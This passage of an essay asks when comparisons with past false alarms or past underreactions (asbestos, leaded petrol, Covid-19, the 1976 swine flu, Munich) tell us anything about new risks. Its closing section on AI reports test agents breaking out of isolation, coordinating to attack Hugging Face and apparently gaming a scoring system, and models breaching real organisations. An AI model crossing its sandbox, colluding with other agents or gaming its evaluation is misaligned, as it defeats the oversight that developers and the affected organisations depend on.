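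To count as a false positive, a case had to meet two conditions. A regulator had to have acted to reduce a suspected risk, and later evidence had to give at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter for the European Environment Agency, list their verdict on every case. Added up, the verdicts are:

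| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk would create another | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

The four false positives were all American. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture urged farmers to plant extra maize because it expected a fungal blight to destroy much of the crop. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather. In 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In 1977 it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. Regulators also spent years refusing to approve irradiated food, which later reviews found safe to eat.

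Few of the critics' examples proved to be false positives under this test. The American Council on Science and Health's review supplied 28 of the cases, alone or with other sources, and only saccharin and irradiated food qualified. Hansen and Tickner attribute seven cases to Wildavsky and judged five of them to be real risks and none to be false positives.

All 88 cases came from people complaining about false alarms, so the study measures how often those complaints met a strict definition. It doesn't show that four in 88, or 5%, of all warnings are false. It also doesn't support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false positives are "few and far between" compared with dangers that regulators ignored, because they didn't count both errors in the same set of warnings.

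Hansen and Tickner's definition also excludes some obvious false alarms. In 1998 a small study suggested that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might cause autism. Large studies found no such link, and ten of the paper's twelve authors later withdrew their support for its findings. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine throughout, so Hansen and Tickner classify the case as an alarm without regulation. That is sensible in a study of regulators, but a count of how often warnings are wrong should include it as a false alarm.

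How doubtful cases are counted matters even more. If all 11 unregulated alarms and all 32 undecided cases were false, the total would rise from 4 to 47, or 53% of the list. Some of those warnings were certainly true, so 53% is too high, but the gap between 5% and 53% shows how much the result depends on the definition of a false alarm. Verdicts also change as evidence arrives. Hansen and Tickner left the link between mobile phones and brain cancer undecided, but a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no association.

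In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argues that the study was too ready to accept risks as real. He objects that it sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and uncertain statistical associations as causes. He argues that even a nonexistent risk could pass as real by such standards. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but are confident that genuine false positives would remain rare in the list.

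### Why the counts disagree

The researchers disagree about individual warnings as well as totals. In the table below, the middle column follows Armstrong and colleagues and the last column follows Hansen and Tickner.

| Warning | List of 26 alarms | Study of 88 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Acid rain | Wrong | Real risk |
| CFCs and the ozone layer | Wrong | Real risk |
| Radon in homes | Wrong | Real risk |
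| Mercury in fish | Wrong | Real risk |
| Second-hand smoke | Wrong | Real risk for lung cancer |
| Mad cow disease | Wrong | Undecided |

Some of these disagreements are about facts, and on radon Gelman gives good reason to think Armstrong and Green were mistaken. Others depend on how a researcher interprets the warning. Armstrong and colleagues list Carson's warning as "DDT and cancer", which leaves out her evidence about wildlife. A researcher who listed it as "DDT and birds" would record a true warning from the same book.

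Whether the warnings about acid rain were right depends on how much harm is enough to make them true. Wildavsky thought acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. A 1996 US government assessment found that most forests showed no known damage, but that acid rain had harmed some sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the east. Hansen and Tickner therefore call the risk real. Someone who remembers predictions of dying forests across the continent could accept the same findings and call the warning exaggerated.

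The warning about mad cow disease is even harder to classify as simply true or false. In 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. The disease has since killed fewer than 200 people in Britain, while some early forecasts ran to hundreds of thousands. The warning that beef could kill people was true, but the highest forecasts were badly wrong, and nobody knows exactly how many deaths were prevented by slaughtering cattle and controlling meat.

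A better count would start from a list that nobody had compiled to prove a point. Researchers comparing regulation in different countries made such a list by gathering almost 3,000 risks from three decades of literature, then picked 100 at random. They studied how strictly governments had treated each risk, so their sample does not show how many warnings were true. To find that out, somebody would still have to write down what each warning predicted and decide in advance how much harm would confirm it.

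Without such a study, the evidence supports only the rough conclusion that false alarms and true warnings are both common among prominent warnings about health and the environment. Mazur's 42% is a better starting point than 5% or 100%, but it comes from warnings about particular substances and products, most of them decades old, so it is weak evidence about a technology that could affect a whole society.

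### Fears that came partly true

Fears about new media seem to be a more suitable reference class for social change. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) compares present worries about social media with earlier ones about radio. In 1941 the American researcher Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Similar fears about television and video games followed.

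Orben describes a cycle in which people worry about a new technology and politicians respond by asking scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no general theory that carries over from the last technology. Before they reach firm conclusions, the public's attention moves to a newer technology and the cycle begins again.

This history does not show that the worries were false alarms, though sceptics might read it that way. Orben explains why worries recur and why research on them makes slow progress, and both could happen whether or not a given worry was justified. If researchers moved from radio to television before finding out what radio had done, the radio panic should be counted as undecided. The fact that people stopped worrying is weak evidence that there was no harm, since they may have got used to it.

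In the 2025 essay *The Doomers Were Right*, the blogger algon33 goes further and argues that many of the mocked predictions came true. The essay starts from the kind of list sceptics use, including the fear of coffee houses. Textile machines did put textile workers out of work, and writing did reduce the need to memorise long poems, as Socrates had feared. The essay also claims that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, but it offers no data for this, and the claim is much more doubtful than the one about textile workers.

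Sceptics chose these examples because they seemed the most ridiculous fears. If several turn out to be partly right, the list is a poor argument that people worry about nothing. We can infer little from this result about warnings in general, for the same reason that we can infer little from the figure of four out of 88.

algon33 also concedes a good deal to the sceptics. Many of the warnings got the details wrong, few of the harms were as large as people had feared, and the essay considers books, looms and coffee houses to have been worth their costs. The disagreement that remains is largely about values. A hand-loom weaver who predicted the end of his trade was right about what would happen. Whether he was also right to oppose the machines depends on how much weight his loss should have against cheaper cloth for everyone else. Sceptics who cite him as a false alarm have usually counted the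 benefits and treated the prediction itself as refuted.

### When a precaution hides the danger

When people act on a true warning, they may prevent the harm, and the warning then looks false to anyone who checks only what happened. This problem is called the prevention paradox here, although the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined the phrase to describe how a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person in it. Counting false alarms therefore requires evidence about what would have happened without the precaution.

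Good evidence supports the warning about the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to limit CFCs, and later amendments phased them out almost entirely. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

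The catastrophic ozone loss did not come, but damage had appeared before the main controls took effect, and scientists could trace its cause. In 1987, instruments on an aircraft flying into the Antarctic ozone hole recorded sharp falls in ozone where a reactive form of chlorine rose. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) later used a model of atmospheric chemistry to simulate what would happen if CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. In the model, the world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The growth rate is an assumption, since companies might have cut production for other reasons. But the measurements make it very hard to describe the warning as a false alarm, as Armstrong and Green do in their list.

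The warning about the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is harder to classify as right or wrong. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Engineers feared that banks, power grids and transport systems would fail when the date changed. Estimates of worldwide spending on repairs range from about $300 billion to $600 billion, including around $100 billion in the United States. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some people concluded that the danger had been invented, and others that the repairs had worked.

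The year 2000 computer fault was real. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch a program fail, and repairs missed some faults. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them the wrong risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. Two women had abortions as a result, and four women who had been told that their risk was low gave birth to babies with the syndrome. It is harder to know whether unrepaired systems would have caused a wider breakdown.

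If repairs were all that prevented a Y2K disaster, countries that had done little to fix their systems should have suffered one. Italy, Russia and South Korea were widely reported to have spent little, and they had about as few serious problems as the United States or Britain. The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K Scare*, takes such comparisons as evidence that much of the spending was unnecessary and that many organisations could have waited and fixed faults as they appeared.

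Defenders of the repairs reply that the countries that spent less generally depended less on old, custom-built computer systems. These countries also benefited from work done elsewhere, because software companies sent corrected programs to customers worldwide and countries that started late could copy others' methods.

Comparisons within one country avoid some of these objections. By September 1999, only 28% of American school systems had their most important computers ready for 2000, and about 1.5 million small businesses had reportedly done nothing. On the first working day of 2000, the US government's Small Business Administration received about 40 calls reporting computer trouble, a normal number, and none was critical. But schools and small firms, which used much of the same equipment as one another, differed from the big spenders in that few of them ran the large, old programs that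 worried banks and power companies.

The evidence from Y2K counts strongly against the prediction that unrepaired computers everywhere would bring society to a halt. It also suggests that many small organisations were right to do little. It is much less informative about the large systems, because almost every major bank repaired its own and there is no comparable group that did not. The warning was probably correct for those systems but exaggerated for most others.

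By a similar test, the swine flu warning was more clearly a false alarm. The United States vaccinated about 40 million people out of some 200 million before it stopped the programme over a suspected side effect. Vaccination does not explain why there was no epidemic, because according to Hansen and Tickner, swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, including in countries without such a programme.

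Whether the government overreacted is a separate question. A soldier had died, the virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and scientists believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. Hansen and Tickner think that even with hindsight, vaccination was not obviously the wrong decision. Critics might answer that the government could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus spread, an option one adviser raised at the time.

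### Extinction leaves no one to count it

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) note in *AI Risk Skepticism* that some sceptics argue human extinction won't happen because it hasn't happened so far. No prediction of human extinction has yet come true, but a count of past warnings could never show otherwise, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom developed this point in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). They argue that people who estimate a danger from the historical record will underestimate it if the danger tends to remove observers. The missing part of the record is the "shadow". They illustrate it with a simple model. A catastrophe strikes a planet with probability P, and if it strikes, it prevents observers from existing there later with probability Q. Among the planets that do have observers, the share with the catastrophe in their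 past is:

P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

Suppose that a catastrophe hits 50% of planets (P) and leaves no observers on 90% of the planets it hits (Q). Only 9% of the planets with observers would then have the catastrophe in their history. Observers who took that 9% as the true rate would underestimate the danger more than fivefold. As Q approaches 100%, the catastrophe disappears from the record, however common it is. The effect is small for disasters that most populations survive, so it gives no reason to distrust ordinary records of floods or chemical accidents.

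In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts that nobody can discover an extinction in their own past, but denies that this biases the record in the way that survivorship bias does. An investor who looks only at funds still in business will overrate funds in general, because she would have found some survivors even if most had failed. Humanity had no such guarantee of being here to examine its past. If the risk of extinction had been high, we would probably not exist, so our existence is evidence that it was lower.

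The two sides disagree about whether someone should count her own existence as evidence. Suppose she is unsure whether P, the probability of the catastrophe, is 50% or 10%, while Q, the probability that it would leave no observers, is still 90%. She finds no catastrophe in her planet's past. If she counts her existence as evidence, the probability of this history is 50% when P is 50% and 90% when P is 10%, which favours the lower figure by 1.8 to 1. If she takes her existence for granted and considers only planets with observers, the probabilities are 91% and 99%, which favours the lower figure by only 1.09 to 1.

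Thomas's position seems stronger. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could correctly say that he would not be there to wonder about it if they had hit him, but he would still have good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, people can learn something from having survived, even though they could not have observed the alternative. Some philosophers resist this because it requires people to treat their own existence as something that might not have been, and they disagree about how to assign probabilities to that.

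Even if Thomas is right, survival is weak evidence about a new danger. If a technology has either a 1% or a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, eighty years without extinction, roughly the age of nuclear weapons, favour the lower figure by about 2 to 1. Two years favour it by only 1.02 to 1. Humanity's much longer survival is good evidence about asteroids and volcanoes, which have threatened people throughout that time, but it provides no evidence about machines that did not yet exist.

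Smaller accidents and near misses do leave witnesses. Gelman thought Armstrong and Green's list trivialised climate change by comparing it with radon, whose harm has a clear limit, but he also held that people can learn about small probabilities by extrapolating from precursors. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that had not been launched, and the officer on duty judged the report to be false. Analysts can count such incidents and ask what stopped each one from getting worse. Their estimate of the risk then depends on how likely those safeguards are to fail together, which they cannot learn from a tally of failed prophecies.

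## When is a comparison with past underreaction apt?

A count of failed prophecies reveals little about a new danger, but a single past case can reveal more if its causes are present again. People who compare a technology with asbestos or Covid-19 usually claim more than that a disaster once happened. They claim that people had good reason to act sooner, failed to do so, and are now making the same mistake. Such a comparison is apt when six conditions hold:

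- Credible and specific warnings existed at the time.
- People discounted them for reasons unrelated to their merit.
- Delay made action more expensive or impossible.
- An action available at the time would have helped.
- The causes of the earlier failure are also at work now.
- Evidence independent of the comparison supports the present danger.

Historians can check the conditions about warnings, discounting, delay and available action without knowing anything about the new technology, but the conditions about shared causes and independent evidence depend on facts about the present.

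### Which warnings deserved attention

A past disaster is a case of underreaction only if there was a credible warning beforehand. Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, warns that people who know how events turned out overestimate what others could have foreseen. Writers on the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, for example, have cited many early warnings that, on closer examination, lack detail or credibility.

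In *Warnings* (2017), the former White House counter-terrorism adviser Richard Clarke and his co-author R. P. Eddy try to identify credible warnings in advance. They call the experts who give them Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. According to Garber's 2017 review, *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, they studied people who had foreseen disasters such as Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident, then drew up a "Cassandra coefficient", a list of 24 factors for an analyst to weigh by judgement. The factors include that the event has never happened before, that nobody in particular has the job of responding, and that the person giving the warning has an off-putting personality. In a talk described in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke gave some simpler signs. A credible Cassandra is a recognised expert in the field,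 works from data, and invites other experts to prove the data wrong.

Clarke and Eddy's factors explain how officials ignore true warnings better than they distinguish true warnings from false ones. An unpleasant crank who predicts something unprecedented matches several of them. Clarke and Eddy would have had to study failed warnings as closely as true ones to learn which factors make that distinction, but Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) notes that they give failures only a little attention. The reviewer, who invests for a living, tried the coefficient on warnings about Bernard Madoff's enormous investment fraud and concluded that it would have given them fairly low priority. The reviewer was also unimpressed by the book's example of an expert who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008, because thousands of equally competent people are always warning about some company.

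Clarke's simpler signs are still a reasonable way to screen warnings, and they count against one of his own. Clarke, who is not a climate scientist, told his audience at MIT that the sea could rise by six to nine metres by 2050 or 2075. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change puts the top of its likely range at about one metre by 2100.

### Why people discounted them

Officials have to dismiss most warnings, and some of their reasons are good. A reason counts against a warning if it turns up more often when the warning is false than when it is true, as a failed attempt to repeat the key experiment does. The price of the remedy doesn't meet this test, because being expensive to prevent doesn't make a harm less likely. According to MIT News, Clarke complains that decision-makers respond to a warning by asking who else believes it. That seems a fair question, since agreement among independent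 experts is evidence, though weaker evidence when few of them have looked at the problem.

If officials had good reasons for their response, they did not underreact, and the disaster shows at most that they needed better information. Political scientists who study these failures often find that officials acted for poor reasons to do with domestic politics. Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that leaders sometimes underreact on purpose to avoid blame, and that this may lead them to overreact on purpose later. Daugbjerg and McConnell (2021), in *Rethinking disproportionate policy making by introducing proportionate politics*, want researchers to consider whether such a decision was proportionate as politics as well as policy. The decision may have been proportionate as politics, but a leader who ignores a warning to protect an election campaign has still not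 dealt with the danger.

The political scientist Randall Schweller explains underreaction by how divided a country is. Schweller (2004), in *Unanswered Threats*, uses the word "underbalancing" for cases in which a state fails to recognise a dangerous rival, chooses not to react, or reacts weakly. A review of his later book on the subject, E-International Relations' *Unanswered Threats*, describes his comparison of France in two periods. Between 1877 and 1898 France did little to counter Germany. Its leaders were split between royalists and republicans and between supporters and opponents of the Church, and republicans feared that a stronger army would help the royalists back to power. After 1898 these quarrels faded, the economy grew, and France prepared much better against Germany. This comparison is stronger evidence for Schweller's explanation than a single failure would be, although Germany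 also became more threatening in those years.

### Delay, remedies and present causes

If a government loses nothing by waiting, it can wait for better evidence, even when the warning is good. Eden had little to lose in 1956 by watching Nasser for longer. Anyone who argues for acting now therefore needs some reason to think that the remedy will become harder to carry out or stop working.

A remedy must also have been available in the past case. Meyer observes that some threats may be too difficult for even the most powerful states to deal with, and he calls a response a failure only if people could realistically have done better. The remedy need not have prevented all the harm. For example, removing a tenth of the dust from a factory is worth doing if it saves lives at a tolerable price.

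Meyer's research also suggests that anyone who claims the old causes are present again should name them precisely. He compared three probable underreactions with three probable overreactions. The underreactions preceded the attacks of September 2001, the 2008 financial crisis and the Russian move against Ukraine in 2014. The overreactions were the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the response to the 2009 swine flu, and the closure of northern European airspace after a volcanic eruption in Iceland in 2010. Three causes recurred in both groups: officials misapplied the lessons of a recent crisis, worked in separate institutions that did not consult one another, or badly wanted a particular outcome.

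The separation of institutions, for instance, led to both underreaction and overreaction. Before September 2001, the FBI and the CIA left a gap between their responsibilities for terrorism inside the United States. In 2010, aviation authorities, whose concern was safety in the air, applied a rule that aircraft should avoid volcanic ash in any concentration. Daily flights fell by more than 80% within three days, costing the industry over $1.7 billion, before the authorities began to relax the rule. Isolated institutions around a new technology are therefore a source of error, but their isolation does not show whether to expect underreaction or overreaction. Meyer thinks news coverage is a better clue, because heavy attention to a risk tends to produce overreaction and neglect tends to produce underreaction. He offers his conclusions as hypotheses, since six cases are too few to test them.

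The need for independent evidence is easy to overlook because a false alarm can meet almost all the other conditions for an apt comparison. A respected expert may give a precise warning that officials dismiss because they dislike the remedy, and delay may be ruinous if the expert is right. But the expert can still be wrong, and people sometimes ignore false warnings for bad reasons.

### Asbestos and leaded petrol

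In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, named asbestos work as one of four dusty trades that plainly endangered workers' health. A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen jagged particles like glass. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's report *Late lessons from early warnings*, that officials ignored the women inspectors' reports although nobody had refuted them. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who claimed to be the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Nobody checked the claim. Murray believed that factories now controlled the dust better, and the inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

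These early warnings justified an investigation more than a ban. When the government finally investigated in 1930, it examined 363 workers and found that 66% of those with at least 20 years in the trade had asbestosis, a lung disease. None of those with less than four years had it. Regulations followed in 1931, but inspectors had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, a finding that the company's directors had tried to suppress. Five years later, researchers in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year. All but two of the patients had been exposed to asbestos, some only by playing on waste dumps as children. The case that Britain underreacted is therefore moderate for 1906 and very strong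 by the 1960s.

Delay was especially harmful because the diseases take between ten and forty years to appear. Whenever researchers measured the harm, defenders of the industry could reply that it came from the dustier factories of the past, and nobody could disprove this for another generation. Workers at British plants in the 1980s also cited the healthy pensioners at the annual party as proof that the work was safe, but this evidence left out colleagues who had died young.

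*The Lancet* argued in 1967 that it would be ludicrous to outlaw asbestos altogether because it could save more lives than it endangered. Asbestos protected buildings from fire, but American refineries had been using mineral wool for insulation since the 1940s, and substitutes existed for most other uses by the 1970s. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have saved the country 41 billion guilders and spared it 34,000 victims, compared with the 52,600 victims the Dutch government expected between 1969 and 2030. Greenpeace is not neutral, but even if the true figures were half as large, the delay was a terrible mistake.

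The reasons for ignoring a warning are even clearer in the case of leaded petrol. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that the additive tetraethyl lead was a "serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would hang low over busy streets. The surgeon general asked the chairman of General Motors whether the company had considered this. Its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, replied that the company had considered it very seriously but had collected no experimental data, and that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead.

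According to Needleman and Gee in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, the company then paid the US Bureau of Mines for experiments on animals, on terms that let the additive's manufacturer comment on and approve the drafts. In late 1924 five workers at a New Jersey plant died of lead poisoning within days of one another. The bureau published its report the day after the fifth death and found no risk to the public. Scientists, including the dean of Harvard Medical School, objected that it had used too few animals for too short a time.

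Alcohol was an available alternative to lead, because it also stopped engines from knocking, but it was expected to be much less profitable. At a government conference in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. It took 50 to 70 years for the United States and then Europe to phase it out. Emissions of lead from petrol were highest in the mid-1970s, at roughly 200,000 tonnes a year. After the phase-out, the level of lead in children's blood fell quickly.

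The European Environment Agency collected its histories of underreaction to argue for precaution, so they don't show how often warnings prove right. But they show two causes of underreaction that someone can look for in a new case: harm that stays hidden for years, and research that the manufacturer controls.

### The first weeks of Covid-19

By the end of January 2020, governments had a credible and specific warning about Covid-19. China had closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million, and the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency. On 31 January researchers in Hong Kong estimated in *The Lancet* that infections in Wuhan were doubling about every six days, and warned that outbreaks in major cities worldwide could become inevitable. Nobody yet knew the death rate or how often people without symptoms passed on the virus.

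On 10 February President Trump said that the virus would disappear by April, though three days earlier he had told the journalist Bob Woodward, in a recorded interview, that it was deadlier than even a severe flu. In March he told Woodward that he had "wanted to always play it down" to avoid a panic. This looks more like Maor's deliberate underreaction than the failure of imagination that Friedman describes, and the two problems need different remedies. The American government did restrict travel from China, but the first test kits it sent to laboratories in February were faulty, so for weeks it could not tell how far the virus had spread.

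Delay was expensive because of the way epidemics grow. If infections double every *d* days, then over *t* days their number multiplies by:

2^(t/d)

A week's delay multiplies infections by 2.2 if they double every six days, and by 5 if they double every three days, which is closer to what several European countries saw in March. In the five weeks between Trump's remark and the middle of March, infections would grow 57-fold at the slower rate and more than 3,000-fold at the faster one.

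The same arithmetic can make a remedy useless. Suppose a health service can trace the contacts of 1,000 new patients a day and now gets 10. If cases double every three days, they will exceed its capacity in 20 days. Hiring twice as many tracers would postpone this by only three days. South Korea tested and traced early enough to control its first large outbreak without a national lockdown. In countries that had let the virus spread undetected, tracers could no longer keep up by mid-March, and governments closed schools and businesses instead.

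Britain's Covid-19 inquiry concluded in 2025 that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. The exact number is uncertain because it comes from a model and many people had begun to stay at home before the law required it. But the epidemic was doubling every few days, so a week very likely mattered. Someone who compares another danger with February 2020 should show that it also grows by doubling, or that it will soon outgrow some remedy that works today. Many dangers grow more slowly and leave time to respond after the first harm.

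### Swine flu in 1976

Fear of repeating a past disaster can lead to a false alarm. In early 1976, up to 230 soldiers caught a new swine flu virus at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and on 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The warning was specific and came from leading scientists. They had a remedy, but manufacturers needed months to produce enough vaccine, so delay could have made it useless.

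The evidence about the new virus was much weaker. Its resemblance to the 1918 strain was a reason for concern, since related viruses often behave alike, but there was little other evidence that a deadly epidemic was coming. Nobody had found the virus spreading outside the base, and the southern hemisphere then went through its winter flu season without an outbreak. American clinics still began vaccinating people in October. The government stopped the vaccinations in December because of a side effect, Guillain–Barré syndrome, which causes paralysis. Later studies estimated about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases in total.

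Officials could have decided separately whether to make the vaccine and whether to use it, as the proposal to store it until the virus spread implied. The risk in waiting came mainly from delaying manufacture. The memory of 1918 was a good reason to start the factories in March, but a poor reason to inject everyone by October, after months without an outbreak. Supporters of immediate vaccination argued that an epidemic might spread too fast for a campaign that began only after the first cases.

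Health authorities made a related mistake in 2009. According to Meyer, the World Health Organization forecast the spread of that year's swine flu accurately but was slow to recognise and announce that it was no more lethal than ordinary flu. Experts had been preparing for avian flu, which is far deadlier, and applied its lessons to a milder virus. An accurate warning that something will spread may therefore mislead people about how much harm it will do.

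### Where Munich differs

Munich meets most of the conditions about the past, though less clearly than asbestos does. Hitler's critics gave credible warnings, and the balance of forces moved against Britain and France while they waited. Schweller attributes much of their weakness to domestic politics. As E-International Relations summarises his account, British leaders put social stability ahead of rearmament, and France changed prime minister 35 times between the wars. Some French politicians thought Hitler was bluffing, others thought only the threat of war would stop him, and others agreed he was dangerous but were willing to let him have eastern Europe.

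Schweller counts a weak response as underbalancing only if the opponent is an "unappeasable aggressor", and governments may learn too late whether it is. Most technologies do not involve an adversary who exploits concessions. Asbestos fibres and lead dust do not respond to threats. A company that sells a dangerous product is closer to the 1938 case because it watches its regulators, but unlike Germany it operates under a government's laws.

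| Condition | Asbestos and leaded petrol | Covid-19, early 2020 | Swine flu, 1976 | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible, specific warning | Yes, stronger with time | Yes, by end of January | Yes in March, weaker by autumn | Yes |
| Discounted for unrelated reasons | Yes, largely commercial | Partly, to avoid alarm | No, the government acted | Partly, for domestic reasons |
| Delay was costly | Yes, over decades | Yes, within days | For making vaccine, less for injecting it | Probably |
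| Helpful action available | Yes | Yes | Yes, but no epidemic came | Disputed |

### AI in late 2026

Clarke and Eddy included AI among seven possible catastrophes in 2017, and since then the companies that build it have given some of the strongest warnings. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, collects several of them in the online magazine Persuasion. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has repeatedly called superhuman machine intelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because the model could attack computer systems.

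Unlike the makers of asbestos and leaded petrol, who denied the danger, AI companies have warned that their products could be dangerous. A manufacturer's admission of danger is normally good evidence, because it hurts sales. But AI companies may benefit from these warnings, since a warning about a product's power also advertises it, and strict rules may burden smaller competitors more. Holding back a product is more convincing than a statement, because it costs the company revenue.

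Incidents during testing are better evidence than either. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed at the end of the same month that its own models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly.

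These incidents strongly support the claim that capable agents can cross the boundaries developers set for them. They are weaker evidence that AI will escape human control altogether. METR concluded that the agents at Hugging Face seemed mainly to be figuring out how the test's scoring system worked, a much narrower aim than seizing power. Developers can also correct a badly configured test. But if more capable systems were going to be dangerous, people would expect to see tests go wrong in harmless ways first. How worrying the incidents are depends on whether safeguards improve as fast as the agents do.

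Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, finds the pace of progress frightening but also reports some evidence on the other side. He thinks AI has become hardly any more persuasive during 2026. He describes another weekly rise in cyber incidents, but in most of them people assured others that there had been no attack and blamed overloaded systems or rushed repairs. He thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but they might not.

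People also disagree about whether governments are discounting the warnings. Miotti says most policymakers do not take the danger seriously, but he also reports that the Trump administration introduced voluntary reviews of AI models before release and used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. He considers this response far too small. If Meyer's hypothesis about news coverage is right, overreaction is more likely, because AI in 2026 is constantly in the news.

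Competition may be distorting the decision about whether to regulate AI. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a Financial Times column in the Irish Times, cites the historian Niall Ferguson's view that the United States leaves its AI companies unregulated largely because it is racing China. This reason has no bearing on whether the warnings are right, since a Chinese lead would not make AI any safer. It may still be a sensible reason not to regulate alone.

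Miotti argues that delay is risky because governments could monitor a ban on superintelligence today but perhaps not for much longer. Almost all of the most advanced chips come from one company in Taiwan, which relies on machines from one company in the Netherlands, and satellites can photograph the data centres that use the chips. If chips and algorithms become much more efficient, smaller groups could build dangerous systems without anyone noticing. This resembles contact tracing in 2020, which could work only while case numbers were small. But Miotti says only that the change in efficiency could come "within a few years", and the argument depends heavily on when it does. Waiting to impose a ban also has benefits if researchers use the time to learn how to control AI systems, though Miotti doubts they can do so fast enough.

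People who accept the danger still disagree about the remedy. Miotti wants an international prohibition that countries enforce with sanctions and export controls. The Financial Times columnist favours a treaty between the United States and China, but expects that the attempt to regulate AI will very probably fail. If no workable policy exists, a catastrophe would still be a missed danger, but it would be unfair to accuse governments of underreacting. Partial measures weaken that excuse, because a government could require better isolation of AI agents during testing without any treaty.

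The comparison with leaded petrol is apt only as an argument for giving outsiders access to AI systems and letting them publish what they find. General Motors paid for the tests on its own additive. AI developers still carry out many of the tests on their own systems, and they have a similar interest in the results. The comparison is already weaker than it was, since METR has investigated the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI has begun to admit outside evaluators.

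The comparison with February 2020 depends on the disputed claim that today's remedies will soon stop working. If that claim is uncertain, governments could take a middle course. They could build the means to monitor data centres now, as the United States started making vaccine in 1976, and decide later whether to impose a ban.

### Two ways to use Munich

The Munich analogy can support opposite policies on AI, depending on who is compared to Germany. Someone who fears China could argue that slowing down means yielding to a rival state, which will use the time to get ahead and then demand more. Reason's objection that a moratorium would give rival countries an advantage could easily take this form. Someone who fears the developers could argue that governments yield to them each time they accept a voluntary promise instead of a law, and that the companies will soon be too powerful to restrain.

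When the appeasement analogy is applied to China, it involves a real adversary that watches what others do. But at Munich, Britain and France gave Germany another country's territory and received little more than assurances. A treaty that limits both the United States and China would be closer to arms control than to appeasement. The comparison becomes stronger if China could secretly break the treaty and gain a decisive lead, so its strength depends on how well inspectors can detect cheating.

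In the version about developers, the companies also adapt to what governments allow, and they may ask for more after each concession. But a government can fine a company, withdraw its licence or close it down, and Chamberlain had no such authority over Hitler. Anyone making the comparison needs evidence that governments are losing this power, perhaps because their economies and armed forces increasingly depend on the companies' systems.

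An AI system could in principle resemble Germany in 1938 more closely than asbestos or a virus does. If it had aims of its own, concealed them and used each new freedom to gain another, concessions to it would be dangerous for much the same reason as concessions to Hitler were. Working out how a test is scored falls well short of that.

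## How do unequal costs of error bear on a risk that looks smaller than feared?

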